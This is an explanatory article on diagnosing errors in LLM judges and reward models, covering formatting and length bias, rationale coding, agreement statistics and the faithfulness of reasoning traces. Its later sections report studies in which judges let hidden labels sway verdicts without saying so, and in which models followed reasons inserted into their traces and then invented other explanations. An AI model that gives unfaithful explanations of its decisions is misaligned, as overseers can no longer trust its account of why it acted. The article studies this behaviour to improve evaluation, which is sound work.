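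The tests for gender and race bias have a similar problem. They add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response, and a judge may mark that response down because the sentence is irrelevant, whatever group it mentions. One reward model reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts in the race test. To interpret that figure, an evaluator would need to know how many verdicts the model reverses when the added sentence is equally irrelevant but doesn't mention race.

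### How strong is the preference for markdown?

Soumik used 50 pairs of responses to compare markdown with plain prose. The style score is the share of verdicts for the markdown minus the share for the prose. In the first version of the study, all five judges had style scores between 0.76 and 0.92, while their position bias was at most 0.04. Style therefore seemed to affect the verdicts far more than the order of the responses did.

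However, the markdown version came first in every pair. When Soumik added copies of the pairs with the responses swapped and averaged the results, the scores fell to between 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-4o's verdicts on the original pairs didn't change, its score with the markdown version second must have been about −0.56 or lower, which would mean it mostly chose the first response regardless of format.

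This is compatible with the study's reported position bias of at most 0.04, because the study measured that bias using two identical responses, which a judge can call a tie. A judge that passes this test may still be strongly affected by order when the responses differ.

The remaining preference for markdown is large for four of the judges, but it depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 on mathematics and factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, in which case some of the preference is justified.

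To find out whether people share the preference for markdown, Soumik and one volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. This is weak evidence about people in general, because one of the two annotators had designed the study and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The much larger group in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* liked structured responses about as much as the reward models did. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different questions, but it remains unclear how much of the markdown preference is a bias.

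The study's length results also changed on revision. The first version reported that all five judges preferred the shorter response when the longer one contained padding. The scoring treated the response in one position as the longer one in every pair, which was wrong for 16 of the 50 pairs. In the corrected results, Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) favored the longer response, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12).

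Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. This is evidence against a simple preference for length in Claude and GPT-4o, which chose the longer response when it contained more but not when it was padded. The other three judges may have preferred either length or content, since a preference for length would explain their choices in both tests.

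### Features that matter only in combination

Most of these tests change one feature and average the results over many pairs, which can hide effects that depend on something else, such as the topic. GPT-4o's style score averages 0.10 across topics, but it is 0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. An evaluator who saw only the average would conclude that formatting hardly affects GPT-4o's judgments.

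Two surface features can also depend on each other. In an invented example, a judge gives a long response 7 points with bullets and 5 without, and a short response 4 points with bullets and 6 without. The average effect of bullets is zero, although they change every score by two points. The evaluator can detect this by making all four versions and calculating the interaction:

$$(7 - 5) - (4 - 6) = 4.$$

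A result of zero would mean that bullets have the same effect at both lengths. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten features with two settings each would need 1,024 versions of every response. A regression on existing verdicts can help choose which combinations to test.

### From edited pairs to natural errors

A feature can have a strong effect on edited pairs and still explain few of a judge's ordinary errors. For example, adding bullets to the worse response might reverse 20% of a judge's correct verdicts. If 5% of natural pairs have bullets only in the worse response, bullets would cause errors in about 1% of pairs. If the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs, bullets would explain about 4% of its errors.

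If a bias causes many natural errors, removing it should make the judge more accurate. But the repaired reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had essentially unchanged average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist the biases in their test set, using additional wrong responses that had the biased features.

| Judge and training | Correct verdicts reversed by edits (%) | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on edited pairs (%) |
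|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B as LLM judge, untrained | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 |
| The same, trained against bias | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as reward model, standard training | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| The same, trained against bias | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

After training, the edits misled the judges much less often, but the judges' accuracy on the original pairs barely changed. The trained judges were also about five points more accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals. Most of the edits put the feature in the worse response, so the judges may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. Filtering out the unclear edited pairs could also explain some of the difference. The test would need pairs with the feature in the *better* response to show whether training removed the bias or reversed it.

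A judge can also improve without losing its bias. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. The most effective for Claude Sonnet 4 combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step analysis and judging in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's style score also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone reduced the style score to 0.49 but raised agreement only to 65.2%. Markdown therefore probably didn't cause most of Claude's disagreements with people on those questions.

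## What the judge's written reasoning shows

A controlled edit can only test a feature that someone already suspects. If none of the commonly suspected features explains an error, a reader may find another possible cause in the judge's trace or rationale, such as a false rule about leap years. But the text may leave out what decided the verdict, so a mistake found there still has to be tested as the cause.

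### Coding errors and correct verdicts together

Researchers usually analyze such texts by coding them, or marking each one for a fixed list of features. One way to make the list is open card sorting, which *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) applied to models' failed attempts to work out what a program would do. Each failed trace became a card, annotators grouped similar cards, and the team refined the groups into named categories.

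Reading a judge's errors is a good way to get ideas for categories, but it can't show which features distinguish errors from correct verdicts. In an invented example, the evaluator with 90 stable errors also samples 90 stable correct verdicts on similar questions. Coders look for two features in the rationales.

| Feature of the rationale | Errors | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Praises the chosen response's organization | 54 of 90 (60%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
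| States a false fact about the subject | 27 of 90 (30%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |

The judge praises the response's organization in most of its rationales, just as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Someone who read only the errors would probably blame formatting. False facts in the rationales are a better clue to the cause, but they don't reliably predict an error. If the judge made 630 stable correct verdicts in total, about 35 of them would contain a false fact, compared with 27 of the errors.

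Correct verdicts can also come with questionable reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared how an LLM judge and clinicians assessed whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. When both said an answer was complete, a GPT-5 Mini classifier found no overlap between their reasons in 49.3% of cases. Different reasons can both be valid, but since mismatches are this common when the verdicts agree, finding one alongside an error would do little to explain the error.

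Some developers now train judges not to reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and a second model approves its analysis. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes the reward depend on how well the judge's reasons match human ones.

Coders who know a verdict was wrong will tend to look for flaws in its reasoning. The evaluator should therefore mix the errors with correct verdicts and hide the gold labels. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), for example, three small language models classified each sentence of a trace without being told which model wrote it or whether its answer was right. Hiding the judge's verdict is harder, because the rationale usually reveals it. Coders may also work out the right answer, so a narrow question such as "Does the text mention organization?"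 is less open to this bias than "Is the reasoning sound?"

### Two analyses of judge errors

*RUMBA* tests whether assistants remember facts from long conversations. A judge compares each answer with a reference and gives it one of four labels: wrong (0), incomplete (1), correct (2), or correct with unsupported extra details (3). Labels 2 and 3 count as right. POLLUX, a model trained to judge in Russian, judged the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the English ones. A linguist then examined cases where a judge's label differed from the human label.

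| Effect of the error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer counted as wrong | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong answer counted as right | 21 | 36 |
| Different label, but no effect on right or wrong | 19 | 49 |
| Total | 77 | 96 |

*RUMBA* concludes that POLLUX leans toward strictness and DeepSeek-R1 toward leniency. The contrast is large, but a judge can be too lenient only about wrong answers and too strict only about right ones, so the error counts also depend on how many right and wrong answers it graded. The judges also worked in different languages and with different prompt formats.

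The linguist attributed 50 of POLLUX's errors and 87 of DeepSeek-R1's to misjudging the key meaning of the answer. This explains little, because the judge's task is to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference, so most wrong verdicts would fit that description.

Many of POLLUX's errors may come from trouble with label 3, which *RUMBA* added to POLLUX's standard scale of 0 to 2. Of its 77 errors, 45 involve that label, which POLLUX either used wrongly or failed to use. In 19 cases, POLLUX gave it to a wrong answer. A wrong answer contains information that the reference doesn't support, so POLLUX may have applied that part of the label's definition but not the requirement that the key meaning be correct. An evaluator could test this by rewording the label or removing it.

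*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied 16 small open models that judged whether answers to questions were correct, with a reference available. The three best judges, limited to replies of ten tokens, made roughly 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Replies that short contain no reasoning, so this finding comes from counting verdicts, as in the table above.

The share of a judge's errors that come from accepting wrong answers can understate how lenient the judge is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge makes 100 errors, 62 of them by accepting wrong answers. It has accepted 31% of the 200 wrong answers but rejected fewer than 5% of the 800 right ones.

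Laddha and colleagues also tested judges that could write up to 8,192 tokens. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with some correct steps and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues say the judge followed the plausible steps instead of checking the answer, and call this "reasoning sycophancy".

That could well be true, but their error analysis doesn't count the traces with this pattern or compare them with traces from correct verdicts. The instructions also differed, since the prompt for short replies told the judge to focus only on the final answer and the other told it to reason step by step. Adding the instruction about the final answer to the step-by-step prompt would show whether the extra reasoning was the cause.

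### When the verdict contradicts the reasoning

In 21 of POLLUX's 77 errors, the linguist found mostly plausible reasoning followed by a verdict that didn't fit it. These errors are relatively easy to investigate because the fault probably lies in the final step, such as choosing the number that matches the conclusion. An evaluator can replace the numbers with words, or have someone who hasn't seen the verdict assign a label from the reasoning alone.

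The output format may affect how often contradictions appear. The prompt required DeepSeek-R1 to give its verdict first and then a short explanation. An explanation that follows a verdict may be more likely to agree with it, whether or not the verdict is right.

When there are thousands of rationales, researchers often use another model to look for contradictions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify each rationale as consistent with the verdict, contradicting it, or unclear. The study instructed GPT-4o not to assess the code itself. Otherwise, GPT-4o might have marked a rationale as contradictory just because the verdict was wrong.

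Automated checks can report contradictions between a judge's rationale and its verdict that people don't see. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for judges, human annotators read rationales from wrong verdicts and inferred which verdict each one supported. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. A program that tests whether one text implies another gave 70% and 14% for the same rationales, so relying on it would overstate sevenfold how often the judge's reasoning supported the correct verdict.

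So most errors by the judges in *PRIMEAPE* were already present in their reasoning. POLLUX's figure of 27% is much higher than 2%, possibly because its scale had four labels, two of them for answers that count as right. A judge can easily pick the label next to the one its reasoning supports.

### Predicting the verdict from the judge's own scores

Some judges score each response on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. An evaluator can then check whether the verdict contradicts those scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures this with schematic adherence, the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the judge's criterion scores predict.

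They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark with 500 difficult user requests. For each pair of responses, the judge compared correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all on five-point scales. Feuer and colleagues fitted the equation

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on pair $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the scores fail to predict. The share of variation that the equation predicts is

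$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. They also fitted a more flexible equation with squares and products of the scores, and took the higher $R^2$ of the two.

| Judge | $R^2$, simple equation | $R^2$, flexible equation | Unexplained variation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2 |
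| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the criteria as instructed. Unexplained variation could come from an unstated preference, perhaps for formatting, or from random noise. It could also come from a judge that follows its instructions, because the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion matters for the task at hand, while the equation uses one set of weights for every task.

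Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, the best single set of weights gives each criterion 0.5 and explains only half of the variation in the verdicts ($R^2 = 0.5$), even though every verdict follows exactly from the judge's scores.

Changes in the weights matter less when the criterion scores rise and fall together. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If correctness and style were that closely related on individual comparisons, and not just in the judge's rankings of models, $R^2$ in the example would be about 0.97, and changes in the weights would explain very little of the results for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

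Missing scores are another possible cause, because the software recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a score from a judge's output. This happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. But if neutral values randomly replaced all the criterion scores in 15% of comparisons, and the scores otherwise predicted the verdict perfectly, only about 15% of the variation would be unexplained. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, the failure rate was 0.8% with one group of models and 5.2% with another, yet the unexplained variation was almost the same. Failed extraction therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the unexplained variation.

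High adherence doesn't show that a judge is sound either. A judge might pick a response because it has bullets and then give it high scores on every criterion. Its criterion scores would predict its verdicts perfectly, and they would be strongly correlated with one another, as they were in this study.

Individual comparisons are more useful than the overall percentage for diagnosing errors. An evaluator can read the judge's explanations for the verdicts furthest from the prediction. If the explanation is that safety mattered more than usual for a medical question, the gap may be reasonable. If the judge scored response A higher on every criterion but still chose B, its verdict contradicts its scores.

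### Do other people assign the same labels?

A claim that 30% of errors come from false beliefs means little if another coder would have put half of those errors in a different category. Two coders should therefore label the same texts independently. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

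$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), an LLM and human annotators agreed on 88.0% of decisions about whether an AI agent's record showed a given type of error, but kappa was only 0.538. Those figures imply that about 74% agreement would have occurred by chance.

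Raters can agree very closely when the categories describe visible behavior. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 judge errors into seven "root causes" and agreed on all but one error ($\kappa = 0.957$). The sample is small, and two people can agree on what a judge did without knowing why.

A category that people apply consistently may be unreliable when a model applies it. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.906 between two human coders for its categories of reasoning failure. Two LLMs then labeled another 600 outputs. They agreed on 90.3% of the outputs with no failure, but on only 7.7% of those where a model kept calculating after reaching the right answer, and on none of those where an early mistake spread through the later steps.

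Beesetty (2026) looked more closely at why labels fail to match in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. The study used twelve models' solutions to mathematics problems in eleven languages rather than judges' traces, but the problem of assigning one cause to each error is the same. Beesetty used Claude Sonnet 5 to check for several kinds of failure, including "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.

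Native speakers and Claude agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct ($\kappa = 0.932$), but they agreed in just 72 of 142 cases (50.7%) on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse. Chance alone would give 45.7% agreement, so kappa was only 0.093.

A second group of native speakers mostly agreed with the first ($\kappa = 0.659$, on the 121 cases where both gave a definite answer), so people could apply the category fairly consistently. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people. On the 106 of these cases where Claude gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the original prompt. The new instructions differed in several ways, including a narrower definition and an example, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Both groups of people also saw the example,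 which may have made them agree more.

Another problem was that half the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category. Beesetty's program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Depending on the order, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. Reporting every category that applies avoids this problem.

Some apparent reasoning failures came from faulty questions. One pair of problems asked what percentage of puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the fact that one owner's 702 puppies had spots. The expected answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Claude found Collapse in 27 of the 32 solutions in those languages, while the two groups of people found it in four and eight. Beesetty found the error by reading the items on which Claude and the people disagreed.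 Someone evaluating judges could do the same, since systematic disagreement between coders may reveal a bad question or gold label.

### Correcting the mistakes in a trace

Despite these problems, reading a trace can reveal a specific mistake that no list of surface features would include. The evaluator can then correct that mistake and have the judge try again.

| What the trace contains | Invented example | Correction |
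|---|---|---|
| A misread instruction | The user asks for drawbacks only, and the judge rewards a response for covering benefits | State that the response should cover only drawbacks |
| A false belief | "1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year" | Add the full leap-year rule |
| An arithmetic slip | The judge adds 17 and 26 and gets 33 | Supply the correct sum |

The corrected prompt should not say which response is better, or the judge could copy the verdict. The evaluator also needs a control prompt that replaces the correction with an irrelevant statement of the same length, such as the rule for converting miles to kilometers, because Tu and colleagues found that even true, irrelevant statements can change a judge's verdicts. If the verdict becomes right with the leap-year rule and stays wrong with the conversion rule, over several runs and in both answer orders, the false belief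 very probably contributed to the error.

If the verdict stays wrong, the new trace can help explain why. The judge may have ignored the correction, in which case the test provides little evidence about the effect of the original belief. But if the trace now includes the correct length of February 1900, 28 days, and the judge still chooses the response that gives 29, something other than the original belief is enough to cause the error.

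## Testing whether the stated reasons caused the verdict

An evaluator can correct a false belief that appears in a judge's trace, but the cause of an error may not appear there. To find out how often traces omit causes, researchers add something to the prompt that shouldn't matter, confirm that it changes verdicts, and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Swapping labels

Suppose an evaluator adds two lines to the February prompt, dating response A to 2025 and response B to 1950, runs the judge, then swaps the years and runs it again. The responses stay in the same order, so position bias can't explain a change of verdict. If the judge picks the later-dated response both times but its rationales mention only clarity, they omit something that affected the verdict.

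Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this experiment on six judges. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short pieces of creative writing from LitBench. Their labels gave a date, a source (such as a human or an LLM), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. All the labels were fictitious. They defined two measures:

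- The *verdict shift rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labels swap places.
- The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that refer to the label. (A cue is any piece of information that might sway the judge without bearing on quality.)

The table gives the date-label results for five of the judges. A positive shift means the judge favored the newer date.

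| Judge | Shift, ELI5 (points) | Acknowledgment, ELI5 (%) | Shift, LitBench (points) | Acknowledgment, LitBench (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the dates on either set, though they shifted its LitBench verdicts by 71 points. Education labels shifted Qwen3-235B's LitBench verdicts by 74 points toward "educated" authors, and it mentioned the label in 13% of its rationales. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the judges acknowledged the labels 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Someone who read only the rationales would have missed most of these effects.

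### What the two rates measure

The shifts in the table don't follow the definition above. They are net differences in how often the judge chose the first response:

$$\text{net shift} = P(\text{first} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first} \mid \text{old, new}).$$

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study of two judges, found no acknowledgments. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when that response had the newer date and 42% of the time when it had the older one, a difference of 30 points.

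At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed to produce that difference, but as many as 86 could have, if 58 moved toward the newer date and 28 toward the older one ($58 - 28 = 30$). As with position bias, opposite changes can cancel out, so the small shifts from gender labels (between −6 and 4 points) suggest only that the judges had no consistent preference for men or women.

The acknowledgment rate has a different problem, because it includes rationales for verdicts that the label didn't affect. Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales about the dated ELI5 pairs, and about 114 of them mentioned the date. A net shift of 32 points means that the verdict changed on at least 32 pairs, which account for 64 rationales. Anywhere from none to all of those 64 could be among the 114 that mentioned the date. An evaluator who wants to know whether a judge mentions a cue that changed its verdict should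 count acknowledgments only on the pairs where the verdict changed. GPT-4o's rate would still be zero under this count.

Judges also mention labels that don't seem to affect their verdicts. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and −3 points, respectively. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes perceiving a cue from using it. In that study, GPT-5.5 sometimes mentioned a response's citations even when it declared a tie. Whether a rationale mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label affected the verdict.

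Marioriyad and colleagues treat every label as irrelevant, which is easier to defend for some labels than for others. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that can't check every claim has some reason to prefer a newer one. The prompt also supplied the dates without comment, which could imply that the judge should use them. Neither reason does much to justify Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on short stories. But even if using a date is reasonable, a rationale that omits it doesn't fully explain the verdict.

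### Reasons written after the choice

The judges in this experiment had to give their choice first and then "a brief explanation". An LLM writes from left to right, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. It may be accurate, or it may be a plausible rationalization of a verdict that had other causes. The experiment did not test hidden reasoning. The judges might have mentioned the date in a reasoning trace written before the choice, or in a longer explanation after it.

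Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges do better when they must collect evidence before choosing. Their set-up treats labels as a possible cause that the researcher controls. If $X$ is the text of the document and its two summaries, $C$ the labels and $r$ the verdict, a judge is "cue-invariant" when

$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X),$$

and when its explanations also stay the same, on average, in whatever respect the researcher measures. To test this, they held $X$ fixed and presented the summaries in five ways:

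- without labels
- with one summary labeled as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older summarizing program
- with those labels swapped
- with a credible but uninformative badge
- with the swapped labels first, followed by a correction.

In most of the experiments, both summaries came from the same LLM and had much the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they gave the verdict first and then a short explanation, they never declared a tie. The table shows how many of their 1,000 verdicts favored summary 1.

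| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts greatly, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the judges were anchored to them. But a judge that favored one label should reverse its preference when the labels are swapped, and none of the five judges did. For three of them, the totals didn't change at all. It's also unclear which summary the swapped labels favor, because it is summary 2 in the paper's formula but summary 1 in one of its appendix tables. The presence of labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it's much less clear that the judges followed the labels' content.

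The study's main measure of anchoring in verdicts is a fraction,

$$\text{LAO} = \frac{F}{F + O + T},$$

where $F$ is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the labels favor, $O$ the increase for the other summary and $T$ the increase in ties, all compared with the unlabeled condition. Decreases count as zero. Because LAO is a fraction of the movement, it can be large when almost nothing has moved. Under the evidence-first method described below, the original labels gave Qwen2.5 7B ten more verdicts for one summary and three more for the other. Its LAO is therefore $10/13$, or 0.77, although the change involves about 1% of its verdicts.

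For the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at pairs where the swapped labels left the verdict unchanged. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the explanation had drifted from the one written without labels:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(\text{labeled}, \text{unlabeled})}{2}.$$

The paper reports an average drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 and describes it as substantial rewriting. By this formula, those values require cosines of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would mean the two explanations have nearly opposite meanings. That is hard to believe when both explain the same verdict on the same summaries, so the result needs checking.

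A second measure tests whether an explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the label-favored side than to a description of the other side. Mistral 7B had the highest score, about 0.43. An explanation unrelated to the labels could be expected to score around 0.5, so this score isn't evidence of rationalization unless it is compared with the score for explanations written without labels.

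### Collecting the evidence first

In the evidence-first method, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support them. It can't change the notes after that, and it scores each summary from the notes alone. The scores determine the verdict.

With this method, the five judges declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs, with or without labels. Only 5% to 22% of their verdicts changed when they learned that the labels had been wrong, compared with 76% to 85% for direct verdicts. Telling a judge that its information was wrong also invites it to reconsider, so part of the 76% to 85% may not be due to the labels. Padding one summary or rewriting it in a more confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts toward that summary, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts.

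Asking a judge to reason by criteria without first fixing its notes made it more susceptible to padding and a confident tone, which changed 8% to 14% of verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give the judge more ways to reward a confident tone.

The ties were mostly right, since the human checkers also found little difference in quality between the summaries. But a judge that answered "tie" to everything would look even more robust, so the method also needs a test on pairs where one summary is clearly better. The judge also sees the labels while it takes notes, so they could still affect which passages it quotes. Hiding the labels until the notes are final would remove that possibility.

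### Editing the trace

A trace comes before the verdict and so can affect it, unlike an explanation written afterward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one around it. A trace is *sufficient* if it contains the information needed to reach the answer, and *necessary* if the model relies on it. A trace can be sufficient but not necessary, as when it lists three good reasons for choosing response B but the judge would have chosen B anyway for its bullet points.

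To test whether a judge relies on its trace, an evaluator keeps the prompt the same and changes the trace. In the February example, there are three ways to do it:

- *Remove it.* The evaluator replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis and asks for the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge didn't need the trace to reach it.
- *Truncate it.* The evaluator cuts the trace after each sentence and asks for a verdict each time. If the judge already picks B before it has written anything about leap years, the written rule probably didn't decide the verdict.
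- *Alter it.* The evaluator changes "1900 was a leap year" to "1900 was not a leap year" and lets the judge continue. If the judge now picks A, that sentence can affect the verdict.

As with edited responses, each test needs a control, such as a paraphrase of the trace. An unchanged verdict can mean either that the judge didn't use the trace or that it worked out the same reasons again without writing them down.

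Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered reasoning traces on a large scale in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, though their models made lists instead of judging responses. They wrote 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with an item that almost always appears in the answer (here, Einstein). They then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the trace, and the model continued from it as if it were its own thinking. Some reasons were plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, while others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans.

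| Model | Item listed, no insertion (%) | Item listed, extreme reason (%) | Item listed, plausible reason (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Text in a trace can therefore have a very strong effect on the answer. The traces these models write on their own may not have the same effect, because the inserted text amounted to an order to omit the item. The requests also had no single right answer. Inserted text might have less effect on a judge when it favors a response the judge would otherwise mark as wrong.

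Where the text appears also matters. In a case study by Hao and colleagues, the model attributed an omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, but treated the omission as its own decision when the same instruction was in the trace. To test a sentence of the judge's reasoning, an evaluator should therefore edit the trace rather than add the sentence to the prompt.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. An answer counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. After extreme reasons, disclosure averaged 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 17.9% for Qwen3-235B and 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. After plausible reasons, it rose to 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. The models often invented another explanation instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

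Some of these rates may be too low. According to the study, the question followed every insertion, but DeepSeek-R1 had still listed the item in 43.6% of the cases with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, where it omitted the item, its disclosure rate in those cases would be about 63% instead of 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

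These results weaken the case for the common shortcut of asking a judge to explain its verdict afterward. A model can follow a reason written in its own trace and then give a different one when asked. In this experiment, the trace was better evidence than the later explanation because it contained the reason that had changed the answer.

### What silence about a cue shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain-of-thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out) unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a cue. A chain-of-thought compresses a large amount of computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being false.

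Zaman and Srivastava gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. For three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning traces did not mention the hint. The researchers then tested whether those traces still affected the answer. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They also retrained models to forget a single step of the reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, in at least half of the cases they could test, at least one step changed the answer when forgotten. Many traces that never mentioned the hint were therefore still involved in producing the answer.

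Researchers have combined prompts and traces from different runs to measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. In a hypothetical example with a judge, an evaluator labels response B as an expert's work and records the probability that the judge chooses B.

| Prompt | Trace written without the label | Trace written with the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the label | 0.30 | 0.60 |
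| With the label | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The *direct effect* of the label is the effect of changing only the label while the trace stays fixed, which is $0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$. The *indirect effect* is the effect of changing only the trace, which is $0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30$. These effects add up to 0.45 of the total increase of 0.50, and the remaining 0.05 appears only when the label and its trace occur together. In this example, most of the label's effect passes through the trace, even if the trace never mentions an expert.

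In traces that didn't mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint had an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was instead metadata containing the answer, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one, which fits after-the-fact rationalization better.

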